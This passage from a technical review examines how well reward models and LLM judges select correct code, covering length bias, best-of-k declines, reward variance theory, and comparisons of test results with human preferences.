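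Neither number is the chance of ending up with a working program. For the same ranking, best-of-2 selection succeeds in only 2/3 of draws, because a draw may also contain two passing programs or two failing ones. For a large set of programs with pass rate p and pairwise accuracy a, the success rate is

$$\text{acc@}2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

which is better than picking a program at random by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). With an accuracy of 0.75, the gain is 12.5 points if half the programs pass, but only about 2.4 points if 95% pass.

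### Code scores in 2024 and the effect of length

The table shows pairwise accuracy on PPE's code pairs, as published in 2024. The last column comes from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which tested the same reward models on planted bugs, using 628 pairs from HumanEvalPack.

| Scorer | Natural mistakes (PPE) | Planted bugs (HumanEvalPack) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.74 | 0.97 |
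| Athene-RM-70B | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.49 | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Rule: prefer the longer answer | 0.31 | – |

Both columns cover short, fairly simple functions, so the difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain the gap. ArmoRM almost always preferred the correct code when the only difference was a planted bug, but it scored close to chance when comparing two separate attempts at a problem. Larger models weren't always better either. The best reward model had 8 billion parameters, and one with 340 billion scored slightly below chance.

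The last row shows that a rule that always prefers the longer answer was right in 31% of pairs. Apart from any ties in length, always preferring the shorter answer would be right in the rest, so it would score about 0.69 without reading the code. That would have beaten 14 of the 15 reward models and language-model judges that Frick and colleagues compared on this measure, so 0.69 is a more sensible baseline than 0.5 for these pairs.

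The prompts may partly explain the effect. Some models kept writing nearly identical programs, so Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied. Wrong programs may then have been longer because they were more roundabout or needed more explanation, though nobody has tested this. In PPE's four other subjects, which include mathematics and general knowledge, the length rule scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

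Length could also explain why a reward model scores below chance. Many reward models learn from people's choices, and in PPE's separate collection of user votes, the longer answer won 61% of the English comparisons. A reward model that had learned this preference would score lower on the code pairs. Testing with pairs of equal length would show how much of each score depends on the code itself.

### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

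Frick and colleagues also plotted the success rate of best-of-k selection for every k up to 32. On code, many of the curves fell as k increased, as some did in Askell and colleagues' 2021 results.

If a reward model's pairwise accuracy is below one half, selecting the program it prefers lowers the success rate even with only two candidates. When half the programs are correct, choosing the longer of two would give a success rate of about 40%, compared with 50% for a program chosen at random.

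A curve can also fall when pairwise accuracy is high, as in the earlier case of a ranker that put one wrong program first out of 100. It may even rise before it falls. Suppose 50% of programs are correct, 45% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 5% have a fault that the reward model badly overrates. The reward model puts the overrated programs first, then the correct ones, then the rest. It gets 90% of pass-fail pairs right, because only one wrong program in ten is of the overrated kind. Selection succeeds if the draw contains no overrated program and at least one correct one, which has probability

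$$0.95^k - 0.45^k$$

| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 70% | 77% | 66% | 19% |

Drawing more programs mainly increases the chance of having a correct one to choose at first, and then, as the number grows, the chance of including one that the reward model overrates.

PPE includes each curve's peak and its value at k = 32 to capture such declines. Averaged over all five subjects, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward peaked at 56.5% and ended at 48.5% when choosing among answers from Claude 3 Haiku. Athene-RM-70B fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

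### Scoring one program or comparing two

A general language model can also act as a judge by writing an analysis and then a verdict. Unlike a reward model, it can look at two programs together. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges, including two reward models, on 5,352 pairs of responses to tasks that involved writing code, repairing code or predicting the right output for a test. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, and strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, so the faults were often subtle.

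Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge on the pairs about writing code, at 82%. Judges that didn't reason at length before answering stayed below 60%, as did both reward models. One of these reward models, AceCodeRM-32B, was trained specifically on code and scored 58%, compared with 98% on the planted bugs in HumanEvalPack.

Jiang and colleagues then had ten of the judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5, and counted how often the correct program got the higher rating. Between 37% and 60% of pairs ended in a tie, and for most judges the figure was close to half. Results for four of them:

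| Judge | Correct program rated higher | Wrong program rated higher | Tie | Accuracy when comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 74.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 67.1% |

Ties explain much of the difference but not all of it. Breaking ties at random would make QwQ-32B right in 69% of pairs, still about 8 points below its result for direct comparison. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would be right in 45%, because it rated the wrong program higher more often than the right one.

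These results are stronger evidence against five-point ratings than against scoring programs one at a time. A reward model's score can take many values, so two programs rarely tie. Paul and colleagues likewise found that models that write out their ratings are poor at telling similar programs apart, and that the strongest existing scorers on their benchmark all gave a plain number.

Direct comparison also has an advantage in the benchmark that it lacks in ordinary use, because every pair contains exactly one correct program. A judge that finds a fault in one program can safely choose the other. In ordinary use both programs may be wrong, and a forced choice would not show this.

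Swapping the order of the two programs also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, so Jiang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This average can hide a weakness that appears when judges select from several programs. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on pairs (72.9% and 72.4%). But when a correct program had to beat every wrong one among five attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 30% of the time and Qwen3 37%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's sensitivity to order.

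### Strict passes and near misses as training labels

Newer reward models for code learn from pairs much like those in the benchmarks. To train CodeScaler, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base with 24,000 contest problems, using test results as rewards. They kept the programs it wrote during training, which ranged from poor to good, and paired those that passed every test with those that failed any. They also used programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so that tidy code for the wrong task would score low.

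On programs from that training run, CodeScaler gave the correct program the higher score in 87.9% of pairs, which Zhu and colleagues also report as an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. The top-scoring program in each group was correct 79.8% of the time, though how good that is depends on how many programs in the groups were correct. Both figures come from the same model and the same problems as the training pairs, so they probably overstate how well CodeScaler does on unfamiliar code. It scored 76.9% on the code part of RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models.

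An alternative is to count a program as good if it passes most of its tests. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version that accepted anything above 70%. If B faced ten tests and only one had a list of negative numbers, B would pass 90% of them and become an example of good code. The first two columns below show how well the two versions chose the best of eight programs. The last two show the average success rate of a policy after reinforcement learning with each version as the reward:

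| Problems | Best of 8, strict | Best of 8, over 70% | Trained policy, strict | Trained policy, over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 41.3% | 40.8% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| CodeContests | 36.8% | 35.9% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| MBPP | 80.1% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeForces | 13.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| Average | 42.9% | 42.4% | 38.6% | 37.9% |

Strict labels were better on average for both selection and training. The advantage in selection was small but consistent. In training, it came almost entirely from MBPP, the easiest set, and the looser labels did better on CodeContests and CodeForces. Programs that nearly pass may still be useful examples on hard problems, where few programs pass every test.

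Using CodeScaler as the reward also worked slightly better than running the tests, which gave an average of 37.0% for the same policy. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 43.4% for CodeScaler and 39.1% for the tests. Zhu and colleagues credit CodeScaler's finer scores, which can differ between two programs that both fail. Because a reward model may give a high score to plausible code that doesn't parse, they gave any program with a syntax error a reward of 0. Any other program with raw score z got ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive.

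### Code outside programming contests

By 2026 the older code pairs were so easy that they no longer distinguished good reward models from one another. Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on a new benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. It covers correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The correctness pairs include existing collections and a new set of bug fixes from GitHub. The table compares CodeScaler with Athene-RM-70B, the best existing reward model on those fixes, and with the largest model that Paul and colleagues trained.

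| Correctness pairs | CodeScaler-8B | Athene-RM-70B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack, planted bugs | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| DebugEval, faulty and fixed contest solutions | 97.5% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| RunBugRun, repairs to contest programs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Bug fixes from GitHub | 75.9% | 79.9% | 93.2% |
| MBPP programs that pass most tests but not all | 43.2% | 56.8% | 89.2% |

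Most strong reward models scored between 95% and 99% on HumanEvalPack, but no existing reward model reached 80% on the GitHub fixes. Paul and colleagues conclude that reward models do poorly outside contest-style problems. The last row suggests that near misses are also hard to spot, but it covers only 37 pairs, so guessing could easily score anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

The drop on GitHub code is less clear evidence because the labels were not based on tests. Instead, several language models had to agree that a change was a real improvement. A language model also wrote the task description for each pair and was told to make both versions of the code equally plausible answers to it. For B and a correct loop, such a description would have to leave open what happens with negative numbers, so a reward model would have little basis for preferring the correct loop. Themis-RM's lead is also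 hard to interpret because Themis-RM was trained on GitHub changes that the same process had selected and labelled, though from other projects and earlier dates.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has no code pairs. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues give no reason in the body of the paper for leaving code out, but they wanted mostly new questions from real users, kept separate from the benchmarks people use to evaluate finished models. Ready-made coding problems with tests would not have fitted that aim. Code appears only in a later check, in which reward models choose among 16 programs for each HumanEval problem.

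The part about questions with several right answers is still relevant to code. For a question like "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If A and C are right, scores of 2 for A, 1.5 for C, 0 for B and −1 for D meet both conditions. Pairwise accuracy measures only the first, so it would still be perfect if A scored 100, even though the second condition would no longer be met.

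A user who cares about speed would want A to score clearly higher than C, but the best existing reward model chose the faster of two programs only 67% of the time. Paul and colleagues trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter model on correctness pairs alone, and it scored 90% on correctness but only 59% on speed. The version trained on all five criteria scored 92% on correctness and 84% on speed.

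## Whether accuracy on these benchmarks predicts the trained model

Reward model benchmarks stand in for training a policy with the reward model and measuring how good the policy becomes, which is slower and takes more compute. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Researchers who have run both tests find that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-k selection fairly well, but predicts those of reinforcement learning much less well, at least among reward models that are already reasonably good. Most of this evidence comes from general chat, and only a small part from code.

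### One base model and nine reward models

To find out which PPE scores matter for training, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times by DPO, changing only the reward model. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer was the chosen answer in each pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models.

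The researchers then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They collected 12,190 votes in six days and converted them into a score for each policy. The scores ran from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap means the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The base model scored 1178, and four of the nine policies did no better.

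The published scores give the following Pearson correlations with the Arena results. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's Arena score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on code pairs, labelled by tests | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on mathematics pairs, labelled by the final answer | 0.75 |
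| Average accuracy over all five automatically checked subjects | 0.60 |
| Agreement with users' votes, all prompts | 0.71 |
| Agreement with users' votes, prompts about code | 0.79 |

(The published scores are rounded. Frick and colleagues give 0.77 as the overall figure for their benchmark.)

Nine reward models are too few to rank these measures with any confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.84 for the first correlation and from about 0.26 to 0.95 for the last. Excluding just one model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, raises the correlation for code pairs from 0.41 to 0.72, because it chose the working program less than half the time yet produced the third-best policy. The nine also include three pairs of reward models from the same developers, so they are not fully independent.

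The experiment also did not test coding ability. Most of the training prompts came from ordinary Arena conversations, 500 came from a general-knowledge test and 500 from a mathematics collection, but none came from a set of programming exercises. Users then voted on answers to whatever they had asked. A reward model's ability to spot broken programs therefore had few chances to affect the result, which may be one reason accuracy on mathematics predicted the result better than accuracy on code.

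Agreement with votes had an advantage as a predictor because votes also decided the outcome. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for answer style, the correlations for agreement with votes fell slightly, while those for the automatically checked subjects did not change. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from voters preferring the same styles in both the benchmark and the Arena.

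Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a measure often predicts little within a group selected for doing well on it. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak. That is plausible, but 0.80 is the highest correlation from many combinations they tried on the same nine policies, so it is probably too high.

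### Ten artificial reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the shortage of reward models by making their own. They trained ten versions of one model after reversing different shares of the preference labels. Each version took a turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the copy had delivered:

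$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average score under the true standard, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained with the copy, and π* is the policy trained with the standard itself.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-k selection and 0.61 for PPO. On code prompts alone, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.53. Accuracy on code pairs predicted the results on code better than accuracy in any other category. This is direct evidence about code, although a reward model judged the programs and nobody ran them. The ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Real reward models have different kinds of fault, such as scoring long answers too highly, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor for them.

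Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. To see what accuracy ought to imply, Wen and colleagues considered a simple case in which a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Their equations for this case reduce to

$$s = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where a is pairwise accuracy, π is the number 3.14…, and s is the expected gain in true quality for each point gained in score. An accuracy of 60% gives s of about 0.1, 75% gives 0.5, and 90% gives about 0.9. If a policy raises its score by two points under a reward model with 75% accuracy, about one of those points is real.

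Some of their reward models did not follow the curve. With one choice of standard, true quality hardly fell with stronger selection, but with another it fell for nearly all the copies, including some of similar accuracy. A systematic fault can produce this fall, for example when a reward model gives its highest score to one kind of broken program, but noise that is independent of the answer cannot.

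### Selection and reinforcement learning compared

Malik and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale and with real reward models. They first used 113 of them for best-of-16 selection on seven tasks, including HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with its average result on the tasks. RewardBench 2 has no code pairs, but scores on its mathematics section strongly predicted how well a reward model chose programs. The 16 answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made too little difference.

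They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The last column below is the average score of the trained policies on nine tasks, again including HumanEval+. The Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
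| Built on Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the resulting policies' scores differ by only 1.2. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, while the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 59.8. The correlation within the row is slightly negative. RewardBench 2 scores did show that the reward models in the second row were poor, but those models had been deliberately made that way.

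The last row is more surprising because its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

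The evidence for this effect comes from three reward models built on one other model, which is too little to show how general it is. The study could only use reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, which ruled out most other families. The average over nine tasks could also hide a different pattern on code. But the same split appeared with other benchmarks in place of RewardBench 2, including PPE, so it does not come from one set of questions. CodeScaler's results hint at something similar for code alone. Its looser training labels did not improve selection on any collection of problems, but they produced better policies on two.

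DPO computes scores from the policy itself, and these scores can also rank pairs of answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared the accuracy of these rankings with the quality of the policy's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. They found little or no correlation for DPO. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, a related method, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

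### Why the spread of the scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-k selection also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, because an answer that scores far above the policy's average is reinforced more strongly than one that scores slightly above it.

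Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about learning speed. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the scores when the policy writes the answers. If the policy rarely writes answers whose scores differ much, the variance is low. The theorem sets a minimum on the training time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount γ:

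$$t \;\ge\; C \left( \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right] \right)^{-1/3}$$

Here S is the set of training prompts, π₀ is the starting policy, and r is the reward model. The factor C depends on γ, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the maximum length of an answer, and how the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The lower the average reward variance at the start, the longer the policy must take to improve. This limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

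The theorem covers any standard language model that writes one token at a time. It assumes that scores lie between −1 and 1, that training moves in infinitely small steps, and that each step follows the exact gradient (the direction in which the average reward rises fastest) instead of an estimate from a few samples. Razin and colleagues prove the theorem using the fact that a low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so they also show that a low variance prevents this.

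For example, suppose one reward model scores A at 0.9, C at 0.8, B at −0.8 and D at −0.9, and another gives the same scores divided by ten. Both rank the working programs, A and C, above the broken ones, B and D. If the policy writes the four programs equally often, the variance of the scores is 0.725 under the first model and 0.00725 under the second. This 100-fold difference makes the minimum training time about 4.6 times as long with the second model, because the minimum grows with the cube root of the ratio. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove the difference, so researchers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling helps less when a reward model has large score gaps only for answers that the policy never writes.

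The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. Two further theorems show that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a policy faster, in a simplified setting where every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. The first shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, which gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The second shows that training with one reward model can be fast from one starting policy and arbitrarily slow from another, while a second reward model has the opposite effect. This may help explain the result for reward models built on a different model from the policy, although Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance.

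### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on general chat prompts with RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other models, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

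| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

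The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first few passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. This lead did not last. Gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

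Across the six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83. The correlation with that gain was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlations are largely due to the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so they cannot show which of the two mattered. They suggest a benchmark made from other models' answers can be misleading, since the reward model with the lowest score on such answers had the highest score on the policy's own.

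High variance was not enough by itself either. In a second experiment with public reward models and several starting policies, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

### The variance of a pass-or-fail reward

These experiments did not involve code, but the theorem does not depend on the kind of text. It also covers a reward that comes straight from tests. If a program earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the policy passes with probability p, the reward variance is

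$$p\,(1-p)$$

If a program passes with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.01. The chance that one of two programs passes and the other fails is twice this variance, so problems that yield few preference pairs also yield little variance. With perfect tests, this reward makes no ranking errors, but it still gives the policy little to learn from on very hard problems.

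According to the theorem, a drop in variance from 0.25 to 0.0099 raises the minimum time only moderately, by a factor of about 2.9, if C stays the same. The slowdown can be much worse in practice because training estimates the gradient from samples. At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 programs in a GRPO group fail 85% of the time, and such a group provides no learning signal. In other groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets the low variance, but the theorem doesn't account for this step.

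A learned reward model can raise the variance by giving different scores to programs that all fail. If passing programs score μ₁ on average with variance v₁, and failing programs score μ₀ with variance v₀, the total is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2 + p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_0$$

Suppose the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.2. At a pass rate of 1%, the variance is then about 0.05, five times that of the tests. The second and third terms are unrelated to telling passes from failures, so pairwise accuracy on a pass-or-fail benchmark gives no direct information about them. Whether the extra variance is useful depends on which failing programs score higher, as Li and colleagues found when they rewarded the share of tests passed.

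### Errors that help or do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, continue this work by asking which mistakes in a reward slow the policy down. They study a simplified policy in which raising the probability of one answer does not directly raise that of similar ones. Training then changes the raw score z that the policy gives an answer at the rate

$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y) - V\right)$$

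where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's current average reward. Two kinds of error usually do little harm. An answer that the policy almost never writes has a tiny π(y), so its reward hardly matters. An answer whose reward is below the average loses ground anyway, so it makes little difference exactly how far below it is.

An error can help if it lowers the reward of a mediocre answer. Suppose a policy writes program A 1% of the time, B 30% and D 69%, and the rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B because it passes half the tests, and 0 for D. The average reward is 0.16. The push on A is 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.0084, and on B it is 0.3 × 0.34, or 0.102. B gains about twelve times as fast because the policy writes it much more often. If B later reaches 90% while A is still at 1%, the probability of A starts to fall, even though A has the highest reward. Setting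 B's reward to 0 makes A the only program with a positive push from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. When similar answers do affect each other, the delay may grow or disappear, depending on whether learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely. A loop that starts from 0 is close to a correct loop, so learning to write B might make a working program more likely. Learning to write a brute-force solution that can never meet the time limit is less likely to help.

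One study tested partial credit on instructions rather than code. Each prompt carried two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave the policy 0.5 for each requirement it met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave it 1 only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded on unequal requirements and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The main pattern agrees with Li and colleagues' results on contest problems.

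The same researchers used their theory to adjust ranking accuracy so that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training will make that answer less likely anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each on general chat prompts. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

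This adjustment is less suitable for pass-or-fail code. If B scores below the average and A scores even lower, the adjusted measure does not count the wrong ranking as an error. That may be reasonable in chat, where the preferred answer is often mediocre and the policy loses little by moving away from it. But in pass-or-fail code, A is a working program with the highest possible true reward, and a score below the average makes the policy less likely to write it.

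## Comparisons of test results with human judgements of code

Researchers who use pass-or-fail marks in place of people's choices assume that people would choose the program that passes. Frick and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this. In their code pairs, the working program was usually the shorter one, but in their separate collection of English-language votes, users usually chose the longer answer. The marks also don't show which program people would choose when both pass, as with A, which uses Python's built-in function, and C, which sorts the list with its own code.

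### Votes on programs that people can run

Long programs are hard to judge by reading them. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of Chatbot Arena that runs the code. A user asks for something, such as a game or a web page, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results side by side, and the user can try them and edit the code. Neither result appears until both are ready, so a quick answer has no advantage. The user then votes for one program, a tie or "both bad".

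The site recorded 14,123 conversations across ten models in five months. The users were unpaid and included 15 volunteers with programming expertise. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes after excluding conversations that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code ran.

They used these votes to test 15 language models in the role of a reward model. Each judge read the user's requests and the two final answers, and predicted whether the user had preferred the first, preferred the second or preferred neither. The judges did this once with the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots. The table shows how often five of them agreed with the voters:

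| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the results improved 13 of the 15 judges by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The other two, both InternVL3 models, became much worse. The 13 that improved gained an average of about 14 points on diagrams, 7 on algorithmic problems, 5 on games and 3 on web pages. The large gain on diagrams makes sense because a diagram is hard to picture from its source code.

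Even the best judge disagreed with the voters a third of the time. The judges had less information, since they saw only an initial screenshot of a program that the voter could use. Voters also disagree with one another, so no judge could agree with all of them.

This experiment doesn't show how running code changes people's own choices, because every vote came from a conversation in which code ran. It also can't show how often people prefer the program that passes, because the users' open-ended requests came without unit tests.

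### Correctness combined with following instructions

In *SWE-IF* (first circulated as *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared votes with test results at the level of whole models. They asked whether users give higher ratings to models that pass more tests, and whether a model's ability to follow instructions about style and format helps explain the ratings.

They wrote 30 such instructions, most of them based on the rules of Ruff, a program that checks Python code for style and common faults. One limits line length, another sets the documentation format, and another allows at most two branches in a function, counting each loop or "if" as a branch. A short program can check each instruction and return pass or fail.

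These checks can disagree with the tests. Of the programs for finding the largest number, C always gives the right answer but breaks the rule about branches because it has two loops and an "if". B has only one loop and one "if", so it follows the rule, but it gives the wrong answer for lists of negative numbers.

Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models on 1,140 everyday programming tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, adding five instructions to each. When all five came in one prompt, the best model on the everyday tasks, Claude 4 Opus, followed all of them on only 46.8% of those tasks. The extra instructions also made the programs less likely to work. On the everyday tasks, they lowered the average pass rate by about 6% of its original value when they came together and by about 9% when they came one at a time.

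The researchers then took each model's rating from the coding section of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, which rests on more than 800,000 votes. They compared the ratings with a mixed score:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Func}$$

IF is how often the model followed a single added instruction, and Func is its pass@1 on the original tasks. The weight α ranges from 0 (only Func counts) to 1 (only IF counts). The researchers looked for the weight that gave the highest correlation with the ratings, using both Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the models.

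| | Everyday tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on instructions, Pearson | 0.4 | similar |
| Best weight on instructions, Spearman | 0.7 | similar |
| Better predictor if only one is used | instructions | tests |

A mixture of test results and instruction-following predicted the ratings better than either measure alone on both kinds of task. On everyday tasks, instruction-following alone had a Spearman correlation with the ratings more than 0.1 higher than test results alone. Test results can predict ratings poorly on these tasks. For example, GPT-4o solved 49.8% of them and GPT-5 solved 46.5%, but GPT-5's rating was 115 points higher, enough to win about 66% of votes between the two.

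On the contest problems, by contrast, tests alone were the better predictor. Instruction-following still had some value. In the published scores for the 23 models with both a contest result and a rating, its Pearson correlation with the rating was about 0.60.

The mixture's advantage is partly built in, because weights of 0 and 1 were among the options and so the best mixture couldn't do worse than either measure alone on the same models. The ratings came from votes on users' own requests, which mostly didn't include these 30 instructions. A model that follows formatting rules well may be a newer and more capable model that users like for other reasons. The study therefore shows that test results leave out something related to people's preferences, but it doesn't show that voters were rewarding instruction-following.

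### Experts comparing two working programs

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both programs are supposed to work. The programs in each pair differ in one of four ways: the amount of commenting, the division of the code into separate functions, readability, or complexity, meaning how quickly running time and memory use grow with the input. Paul and colleagues' benchmark also goes beyond correctness, but it treats one program in each pair as the better one, whereas this study did not designate a better program in advance.

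The researchers recruited 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. The raters also read a short description of how the two programs differed. The table gives the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair:

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts |
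|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into functions | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

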